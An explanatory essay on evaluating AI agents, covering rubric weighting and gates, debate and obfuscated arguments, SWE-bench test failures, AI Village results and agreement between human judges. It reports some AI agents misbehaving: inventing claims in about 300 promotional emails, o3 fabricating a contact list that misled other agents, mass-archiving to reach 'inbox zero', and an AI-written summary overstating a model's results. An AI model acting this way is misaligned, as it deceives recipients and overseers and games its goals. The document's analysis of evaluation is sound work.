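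Suppose someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack to an AI model. The decisive criterion, with weight 5, is that the answer tells them to call an ambulance now. Ten minor criteria, such as plain language, a kind tone and an explanation of possible causes, have weight 1 each, so the total weight is 15. Answer A tells the person to call an ambulance and meets four of the minor criteria. Answer B meets all ten minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance.

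| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, decisive weight 5 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Weighted sum, decisive weight 11 | 15/21 = 0.71 | 10/21 = 0.48 |
| Gate on the decisive criterion | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the dangerous answer wins even though every verdict is correct. A weighted sum lets any criterion compensate for any other, so ten small advantages outweigh one large failure, even at a weight of 5 to 1, which may have looked generous to the person who chose it. To beat B, an answer that mentions the ambulance would also need at least six minor points.

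Raising the decisive weight above 10 solves this case, because the minor criteria together can no longer match it. But the rubric's writer has to remember to raise it again whenever someone adds minor criteria. A gate avoids this problem by directly encoding the rule that no amount of kindness makes up for failing to mention the ambulance.

Gates also have drawbacks. In *Agents' Last Exam*, one task asks for an orchestral recording to be turned into a printed score, a music file and a screenshot. An agent exported the music file, but the grader could not confirm the other two, so the agent scored zero before any notes were compared, the same score as an agent that did nothing. A gate also makes the score depend heavily on one verdict. If the judge wrongly decides that answer A never mentioned an ambulance, A drops from 9/15 to 4/15 under the weighted sum, and to 0 under the gate.

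Gates therefore suit requirements that are essential and easy to check accurately. Sun and colleagues use one for machined parts, where the cutting tool must not collide with anything. If the tool collides with something in the simulation, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is 0.70 times the share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the reference, plus 0.30 times the share within 2 mm.

Jin and colleagues use several scoring levels instead of a single gate, so failed apps can get different scores. An app scores 0 if its code is invalid and 0.1 if the code is valid but wouldn't run. If it would run, it scores between 0.2 and 1, with a deduction for each fault based on its severity and the kind of requirement it affects. These deductions add up, so an app without its main function can score higher than one that works but lacks three visual effects. Before scaling, the first app loses 0.35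 for a completely missing core feature, while the second loses 0.15 for each effect, or 0.45 in total. The total deduction also depends on how the writer divided the requirements, because one fault that violates two overlapping items can be deducted twice.

A high pass mark can exclude many of the results that a gate would exclude. To pass an EverydayBench task, a result must score at least 85% overall, with no component below 3 out of 5. When Huang and colleagues removed the second condition, only 5 more of 1,463 runs passed. The increase was small because, with four equally weighted components, a result with a component below 3 can reach 85% only by scoring 5, 5, 5 and 2. In the ambulance example, a pass mark of 11/15 would exclude B and every other answer without the decisive point, but it would also exclude A.

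Averaging across tasks can hide failures, just as averaging across criteria can. A model that handles 99 ordinary questions well and one emergency badly will still have a high average. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but that performance fell by a third in the worst case and remained unreliable in emergencies.

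A holistic judge can avoid these problems by treating the failure to mention an ambulance as disqualifying in this conversation and irrelevant in one about a mild rash. But as with the 2022 Minecraft judges, nobody can see which trade-offs the judge made.

Sometimes the holistic verdict also tracks quality much better. In JudgmentBench, an experiment on legal work, Chen and colleagues tested how well pairwise comparison and rubric scoring could recover the correct ranking of several pieces of work. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, pairwise comparison scored 0.908 and rubric scoring 0.150. Criteria that look careful can therefore produce a nearly useless ranking, though it isn't clear from these results alone whether the rubrics missed important requirements, the judges applied them badly, or the scores were added up in the wrong way.

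### When every step looks sound

When a task is split into steps, every step can pass its check while the whole fails. In 2021, Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The model could not take in a full book, and people judging its summaries could not spend days reading one. So the model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People gave feedback on the individual steps, so most of them did not need to read the book.

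The method produced sensible summaries, and about 5% of them matched the quality of human ones. But the summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context, and many read like lists of events. Suppose a character in a detective story puts away an umbrella in chapter 3, and chapter 30 reveals that it was the murder weapon. A good summary of chapter 3 would leave the umbrella out, and a person checking only that step would approve. Only someone who knows the ending could see the mistake. Models can now read an entire novel at once, so nobody needs this method for books, but the same kind of mistake can happen in any project too long for one checker to follow.

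In this example, a reader of the whole book could at least point to the missing umbrella. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder case in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). They were studying debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One system argues for an answer by dividing its argument into steps. A second system picks a step to challenge, the first divides that step further, and they continue until the disputed point is simple enough for a human to judge. Supporters of debate hoped that any false conclusion would rest on at least one false step, which the opponent would find and expose.

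Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can produce a long argument in which every step looks sound and nobody, including the debater, can locate the flaw. If an argument has 100 necessary steps, each seems 99% likely to be right, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The opponent can correctly say that the argument is probably wrong, but any step it challenges will probably survive. If exactly one step is false, a challenge to a random step finds it 1% of the time.

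The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because some of those arguments are sound. If the judge did, a dishonest opponent could defeat a long, sound argument just by insisting that it contained a mistake somewhere.

A formal proof avoids the problem because a program checks every step with certainty. The problem arises when the checks are uncertain, or when there is time for only a few of them. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras made progress on it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by having the second system estimate how likely each step is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. They proved that an honest debater can then win without much more computing than its opponent, provided that the conclusion is stable, which roughly means that it doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.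 An argument that fails because of one small error among 100 steps may not meet this condition.

### A test for when splitting is safe

Evaluators can test a rubric or a set of milestones before relying on it. This requires a few examples of finished work and some time from people who know the field.

1. **Try to make a bad result that passes.** An expert reads the criteria and designs a result that meets all of them but that no user would want. If this is easy, a requirement is missing. If it stays easy after several rounds of additions, the criteria can't replace a judgement of the whole.
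2. **Break the connection between two good parts.** Take a good result and replace one part with an equally good part from another, so that the two no longer fit together. Some verdict should change.
3. **Compare the rankings.** Experts rank about a dozen complete results without looking at the rubric. Several should be very good, and at least one should be excellent apart from a single fatal fault. The rubric's scores should put them in nearly the same order.
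4. **Plant one error in the work.** If people will check the steps separately, hide a serious mistake in one step and see whether they find it. If they don't, someone also has to check the final outcome directly.

The first three steps apply to criteria and the fourth to milestones. Passing the test is evidence only about results similar to the ones tried, so the test needs repeating when agents start to produce different kinds of results.

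The task of recommending studio flats would probably pass, since it is hard to invent a useless recommendation that stays within the budget, cites accurate listings and weighs the options sensibly. The 2026 success criterion for the Minecraft waterfall would fail at the first step, because a trickle seen from up close satisfies it.

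## What software tests and real-world numbers miss

A false pass occurs when a check accepts a result that doesn't achieve the goal, such as a trickle that satisfies the 2026 waterfall criterion. A false fail occurs when a check rejects a result that does achieve the goal. Both errors also occur with measures that leave little room for opinion, such as software tests or the amount of money a charity received.

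### Code that passes its tests

In open-source software, anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a pull request. The project's maintainers either merge the change, making it part of the project, or ask for improvements. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, reuses old pull requests. An agent receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before a person fixed it. After the agent attempts a fix, a program runs the tests that came with the human fix, which the agent never sees. Some tests fail until the problem is solved, and others check that everything else still works.

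METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, compared scoring by software tests with a fuller review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. The researchers took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

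The researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, asking whether a maintainer could merge each one without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was fit to merge. The review looked for five types of failure:

| Type of failure | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
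| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these problems. All but the first were about as common in attempts that passed the tests as in attempts that failed, although only four attempts passed, which is too few to show a small difference.

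One of the four attempts passed even though it didn't implement the core function correctly, which better tests could catch. The other three did what the tests required but still weren't finished. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help with these three, because those tests compare the code's output with the right answer, and missing documentation doesn't change the output.

Tests can miss clumsy code because it may not change a program's output. In one task, an agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. Its code includes an instruction for texts with a length of zero, but the line before it always makes the length at least one, so the instruction can never run. A person can see this by reading the code, though not by comparing outputs.

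A false pass can still be most of the way to a good result. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt fit to merge. For attempts that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original job took. These are rough estimates by people who had not written the original code. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, so the same work might be good enough for a small private program.

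### What maintainers would merge

The 2025 study tested one model, and its own researchers reviewed the output. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by five AI models. The patches addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had screened for unfair tests. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the patches they reviewed, but not which ones.

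To find out how strict the maintainers were, the researchers also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers approved 68% of these, so the researchers divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval, for example, scored 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, compared with 35 points before it. About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

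The adjustment assumes that a good AI patch is as likely as a good human one to be rejected by chance. That seems reasonable, though the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. In other ways the review was generous to the agents. For instance, the maintainers ignored missing tests, the most common problem in the 2025 study.

Some rejections were for poor style, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the problem at all. The approval rate barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor Claude Opus 4, but the reasons for rejection showed progress, because many patches went from failing the tests to having only quality problems.

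Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had only one attempt each. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the flaws in the patches. The study is evidence against inferring that an agent scoring 60% on the benchmark could resolve 60% of a project's problems on its own.

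The choice of standard also changes estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the automatic tests on a task that takes a person about 50 minutes, but it had the same chance of getting the maintainers' approval only on a task that takes about 8 minutes. Whether the gap is growing is less clear. Approval rates rose more slowly than test scores across all five models, but the difference was small and very uncertain among the models that had been the best of their time.

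### Good work that fails its tests

*τ²-bench* is a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In one task involving a flight booking, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent failed the test as written but found a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen.

This is a false fail if the goal is to help the customer. An airline might disagree, since it may not want its agent to point customers to gaps in its rules. The people who write the test have to decide whose goal the test measures.

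OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes less debatable cases. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check what it does. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check for fixes for two other bugs.

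OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In the March 2026 study, however, maintainers looked at a few patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

These figures differ partly because faulty tests account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. A weak agent fails mostly because its code is wrong, and a stronger one makes fewer such mistakes. By early 2026 the best score on the benchmark was 80.9%. The remaining 19% was not much larger than the 16% of problems with known flaws, so a further rise in the score would have been hard to interpret.

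An agent can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a setting with a particular name, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the name from a later version of the software. Tests like this fail agents that solve the stated problem in a different way.

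OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected valid solutions, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports a separate audit, puts the share of tasks that are unsolvable as written at 15% to 24%.

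### Turning maintainers' standards into checks

Automated checks can cover some of what maintainers look for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would require before merging a change. Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

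One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. A test that passes there can't detect the bug. Another check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. An AI model can adapt the benchmark's tests to the function names an agent chose, so that correct code doesn't fail because of its naming. A program then runs the adapted tests. Each task's writer also tries to write a bad solution that passes and a good one that fails.

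One task shows why maintainers might reject code that works. The agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same message either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. Running the current program can't reveal this problem, so the maintainer made proper use of the function a separate requirement.

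Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, on which the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This version puts more weight on requirements the task leaves unstated, such as fixing the same bug in a second place where it occurs. The score is a weighted sum with gates for the essential requirements, so 45.5% isn't the share of tasks with a mergeable solution. But it suggests that models much newer than those in the METR studies still often fall short of maintainers' standards, at least on difficult tasks.

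### When people really do merge the code

Merge rates on real projects also give evidence of what maintainers accept. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that projects had merged 71% of them, including 84% of those that changed documentation. The overall rate is much higher than the approval rates in the controlled studies, but the two aren't directly comparable because people decide which jobs to give an agent and may choose ones they expect it to do well. The rejected changes also tended to be larger.

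People may also have fixed the agent's work before merging it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 pull requests by hand and concluded that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent. Some merged requests depended on reviewers' feedback or on code that reviewers added themselves, and some rejections had more to do with how the project was run than with the agent's work.

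Projects can merge an agent's change even when it doesn't achieve its goal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' changes that were meant to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the researchers' criterion, while 9 made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the change worked.

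### Money, guests and subscribers

For goals outside software, evaluators can count results in the world. The four agents that drew 23 people to a party in San Francisco were part of the AI Village, in which AI Digest gives agents their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. Between April and December 2025, 19 models took part and pursued 16 goals. Among the results that Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports are these:

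| Goal | Result | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | About $2,000 | People helped the agents through the chat |
| Hold an event | 23 guests | Whether the guests enjoyed it |
| Sell merchandise | About $200 in sales | Some buyers were already following the project |
| Run an experiment on people | 39 participants | The experiment had no control condition |
| Build an audience on Substack, a newsletter site | 98 subscribers for the most popular blog | Whether subscribers read the posts |

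The agents recruited 39 people, which is a real achievement, but their experiment could not answer its question because it had no control condition to compare the participants' responses with. The number of participants is a reasonable measure of recruitment, but judging the research by it would miss this flaw.

The donation total is a good measure of the effect, because two thousand dollars does a charity the same amount of good whoever raised it. It is a worse measure of the agents' ability, because human viewers gave advice and publicity around the project helped attract donors.

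Counts can also hide how an agent got its results. While promoting a poverty-benefits website and a game, Claude models tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the models had made up many of the addresses. Any visitors the emails brought in would have raised the visitor count whether or not the claims were true.

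The count of an agent's successes also depends on who does the counting. For one goal, the agents designed a benchmark and tested themselves on it. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, a summary written by an AI model, credits Claude Opus 4 with completing more than 50 of the tests. Tekofsky later reported that Opus 4 had done only a fraction of them.

### An empty inbox and a won game

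A number can be accurate even when the agent has missed the goal. When the agents had to reach "inbox zero", Gemini 3 Pro emptied the inbox by archiving every email at once. People usually want an empty inbox because it means that someone has dealt with the messages, but archiving a request doesn't answer it.

In the Village's chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. The results correctly recorded who won, but they no longer measured how well the agents themselves could play. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the goal, since asking Stockfish is sensible if someone only needs the best move in a position.

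An empty inbox normally comes from answering emails, and a chess win from playing well. But an agent can get either result in other ways, and the result alone doesn't show how. An evaluator has to look at the run, for example by checking whether urgent emails got a reply and which program chose the chess moves.

### Why better agents raised less money

In 2026 the AI Village repeated its charity fundraiser with newer models, aiming for a similar number of hours. The new agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

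This comparison is confounded, meaning that something else that affects the result changed along with the thing being compared. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) lists several such changes. In 2025, most donations came from people who were following the agents and could talk to them in the chat. In 2026, the chat was closed to humans, fewer people were excited about the project, and a fundraiser run by AI agents was no longer a novelty.

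The agents had also just spent a week on social networks for AI agents, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging site, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The agents' choice of audience is harder to dismiss as bad luck. The previous week's activity may have influenced this choice, but a good fundraiser would have noticed that other AIs had no money and were unlikely to donate.

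AI Village considers it obvious that the newer agents are not worse at fundraising. That is plausible given what else they can do, but we can't infer it from the $510 in donations. So many things changed at once that we don't know whether the old agents would have raised more or less under the same conditions.

A fairer test would run old and new agents at the same time, under the same rules, and randomly assign possible donors to either group. Each group would need several fundraisers, because one generous donor could decide the result of a single one. The test would still be imperfect, since people might hear about both appeals.

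Random assignment doesn't help if people can avoid it. An earlier trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. In a follow-up, some programmers declined to take part or left out some of their work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer tools probably speed programmers up by more than the raw results suggest, but that the method has become unreliable.

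### What Apple's approval showed

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a test in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks in a realistic setting. People may help if the agent gets stuck, and researchers judge it mostly by studying what it did rather than calculating a score. In the first test in their project, CRUX, an agent published a breathing-exercise app in Apple's App Store.

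The researchers were more interested in the steps around the programming than in the programming itself. The agent had to obtain the certificates that identify an app's developer, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple's approval, which the researchers did not control, showed that the agent could complete this process.

Apple approved the app despite the invented phone number, the sound switch that did nothing, and obvious formatting errors in a picture in the store listing. The researchers noticed the phone number only when they reviewed the record of the agent's actions. Because Apple raised no objections, the researchers also couldn't see how the agent would respond to a rejection.

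The agent also had some help. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or faults in the researchers' setup, and once because the agent failed to find login details it had already received. Before the run, the researchers spent about eight hours preparing the agent's computer and accounts, and did two practice runs that didn't involve Apple.

The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Most of the rest was spent checking every few minutes, for ten days, whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, the agent cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour by loading less of its history each time. Someone publishing many apps could check far less often, so $1,000 is a poor estimate of the cost per app.

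A vague goal can make a result hard to interpret. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux, a huge operating system, and passed a large share of the standard tests, but users then reported that, as supplied, it could not compile "hello world", the first exercise in most programming courses. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed about the project because it lacked a clear statement of what it was measuring. It was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software ready for other people to use.

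### What a single run can establish

A successful run proves that something is possible, at least with the help and conditions in that run, but it is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt, so one success in one attempt can't rule out a rate that low with 95% confidence.

For some purposes, knowing that an agent can succeed at all is enough. If each submission costs $25 and Apple approves one in twenty, a spammer pays about $500 per published app and can ignore the failures. This is why Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing their results. A company that relies on an agent for every release needs it to succeed consistently. As Anthropic points out, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³).

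A single failure is weaker evidence of what an agent can do than a single success. The agent might have failed because a program crashed or a website blocked automated visitors, and it might succeed with a small change to the setup.

Single runs are also poor for comparing agents. If two agents each succeed at a task half the time and each tries it once, there is a 50% chance that exactly one succeeds and appears better. More runs would reduce the effect of chance, but at $1,000 a run this soon becomes expensive. Conditions may also change between runs, for example if someone publishes a guide to the task that later agents can find online.

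Results from the AI Village are also hard to interpret because its agents remember their past and influence each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong places, recorded these mistakes as software bugs and then expected more bugs. Tekofsky notes that a fresh copy of the same model might not have developed this habit. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that it existed, which wasted more than eight hours of everyone's time. Claude models did best on nearly every goal in 2025, but it is hard to know how much of this was due to the models themselves because the group had only one copy of each.

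The Minecraft contest could compare agents because each one started in the same set of game worlds and judges saw many pairs of attempts. Real-world runs can't be repeated from the same starting point, because nobody can return San Francisco, or the donors to the first AI fundraiser, to the state they were in before the agents began.

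## Human judgement as the standard

Software tests can't show whether an appeal to donors is moving, and the number of guests at a party doesn't show whether they enjoyed it. For questions like these, evaluators ask people who know the subject, but those people often disagree. In METR's 2026 study, for example, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once merged.

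### Scores, rubrics and comparisons

An evaluator can ask judges for an absolute score, such as a mark out of ten. Each judge then needs to see each result only once, and the mark can be interpreted without grading any other work. But judges use scales differently. Two judges with the same opinion of a result may give it a 6 and an 8, and a judge may become stricter over a long session.

A rubric reduces this problem because a criterion such as "cites a current listing" leaves less room for interpretation than a score of "7 out of 10", but someone has to decide beforehand which criteria matter and how much. Pairwise comparison, which the Minecraft judges used, needs neither a shared scale nor a list of criteria.

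To turn comparisons into ratings, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every contestant a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the model assumes that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

The Elo system, which chess players use, expresses the same idea in points. A contestant's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, so if A leads B by d points,

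P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose judges prefer A's work in 70% of comparisons. The odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.33, and the base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 0.368. Multiplying by 400 gives A a lead of about 147 points. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

The model also predicts the outcome for pairs that nobody compared. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A leads C by 294 points and should win about 84% of their comparisons. Judges therefore need to see only some of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 results.

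The prediction depends on quality being a single quantity, an assumption that can fail when judges have different priorities. If one judge ranks three designs A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model gives all three designs the same rating, although no judge thinks they are equally good.

As with the Minecraft ratings, only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction. Evaluators can give the scale a fixed point by including a person's work in the same comparisons.

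### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who mark results as pass or fail will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of items on which they agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose two judges agree on 80% of items and each passes 70% of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an item 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so e, the agreement expected by chance, is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the judges achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

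Chance agreement rises as verdicts become more one-sided. Two judges who each fail 95% of items at random will agree on more than 90% of them, so raw agreement is a poor guide when nearly everything fails.

### Experts comparing professional work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers 44 occupations, from nursing to accountancy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into tasks, such as preparing a profit-and-loss report for a music tour. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled results, including one by a human professional (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025).

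The results were unlabelled, but the experts may sometimes have guessed which ones came from an AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts judged 47.6% of its outputs to be as good as the human's or better. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, again from human judges.

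The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained by OpenAI agreed with them 66% of the time. For both figures, a verdict counts as 1 if the AI's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so if one verdict is a tie and the other a win, they count as half an agreement.

Neither figure, 71% for the human experts or 66% for the automated grader, corrects for chance. Two graders who picked among the three verdicts at random would score about 56% by this formula. The human experts were therefore 15 points above chance and the automated grader 10, which makes the gap between them look larger than the raw figures do. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, less suitable because their verdicts are ordered, but a weighted version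 of kappa exists for ordered verdicts.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Chance probably raised agreement too. GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If there were no ties, two graders who each preferred the human's work 87.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons by chance.

A later automated judge did about as well. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. That sample is too small to show an improvement, and the scoring differed because it counted ties as wins.

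An agreement rate of 71% is less of a problem when comparing models than when judging one piece of work. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, so random mistakes largely cancel out over almost 2,000 verdicts. A single verdict is much less reliable. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's work.

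### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. The researchers bought most of the projects, with their original instructions and finished products, from the freelancers who had done the work. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

The researchers first tried writing a rubric for each project, but found that an agent's work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. So three evaluators now study the instructions and both versions, and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the work they had ordered. They explain their verdicts in writing, and the majority decides.

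At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes this figure from Anthropic's published comparisons, which also list about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The half-point difference between those two is roughly one project.

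Some of the early rise came from a better setup for the agents. For the July results, agents had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The score therefore measures the model and its setup together.

Evaluators also compare agents with each other, which reveals differences even among agents that nearly always fail. In 2025 Manus had an Elo rating of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411. Under the Elo formula, a 98-point lead means that judges should prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues set the human professionals' rating at 1,000 on the same scale, which implies that Manus should beat a professional about 6% of the time. Evaluators accepted only 2.5% of its work, so the formula fits only roughly when ratings are this far apart.

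Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of the accept-or-reject verdicts, but this is hardly evidence that they recognise the same successes, because there were almost none. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95.1% of them. The same 94.4% would be much stronger evidence for an agent that passes 41.3% of projects, since chance agreement would then be about 52% and kappa would be 0.88.

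Mazeika and colleagues expected the high agreement between evaluators to fall as agents' work became more complex. When evaluators compared two agents and could call a draw, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to count.

A standard such as "would a client accept it?" can also give a different impression of similar work than a rubric score does. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on the rubric in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which included newer models, found that none of the six models tested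 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Two committees, one pile of papers

Scientists have tested their own judgement in a similar way. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent each of 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Since the conference accepted only 22.5% of papers, this means one committee would have rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.26.

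The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if another committee had chosen it.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the 2014 papers. They attributed half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Higher scores did not correlate with more citations over the following seven years among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are only a proxy for a paper's value, but the result suggests that people can apply a minimum standard more reliably than they can pick the best of several good pieces of work.

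### Grades that criteria don't settle

Teachers have argued about rubrics for longer than AI researchers have. In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), the education researcher Royce Sadler describes a familiar problem in which a teacher marks an essay against published criteria and gets a middling total, yet is convinced that the essay is outstanding. Other essays score well on every criterion but seem mediocre.

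Sadler argues that better wording can't remove the problem. Any list includes only a few of the many qualities that could matter in an essay, and a marker may not realise that a missing quality matters until a particular essay makes it obvious. The marker can add that quality to the list, but another essay may reveal a different omission. The criteria also overlap, and no formula captures how they work together, so two teachers could apply the same list faithfully and reach different grades. Sadler prefers to judge the whole essay first and then give whatever reasons explain the judgement.

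This shows that a list can be incomplete, but not that the teacher's overall impression is right when the two conflict. The impression might come from fluent prose that hides a weak argument, or from knowing who wrote the essay. Published criteria protect students against such favouritism and let them prepare.

Some schools and exam researchers avoid lists by rating work through many pairwise comparisons, a method known in education as comparative judgement. Ian Jones and Matthew Inglis tested it on mathematics in *The Problem of Assessing Problem Solving* (2015). Experienced examiners wrote an exam without having to produce a marking scheme, and 750 pupils took it. The questions were less structured than usual and involved more real problem solving, but experts could still judge the answers consistently by comparing them. The need for a marking scheme had apparently been limiting what the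 examiners asked, much as the need for automatic grading limits which tasks get into AI benchmarks.

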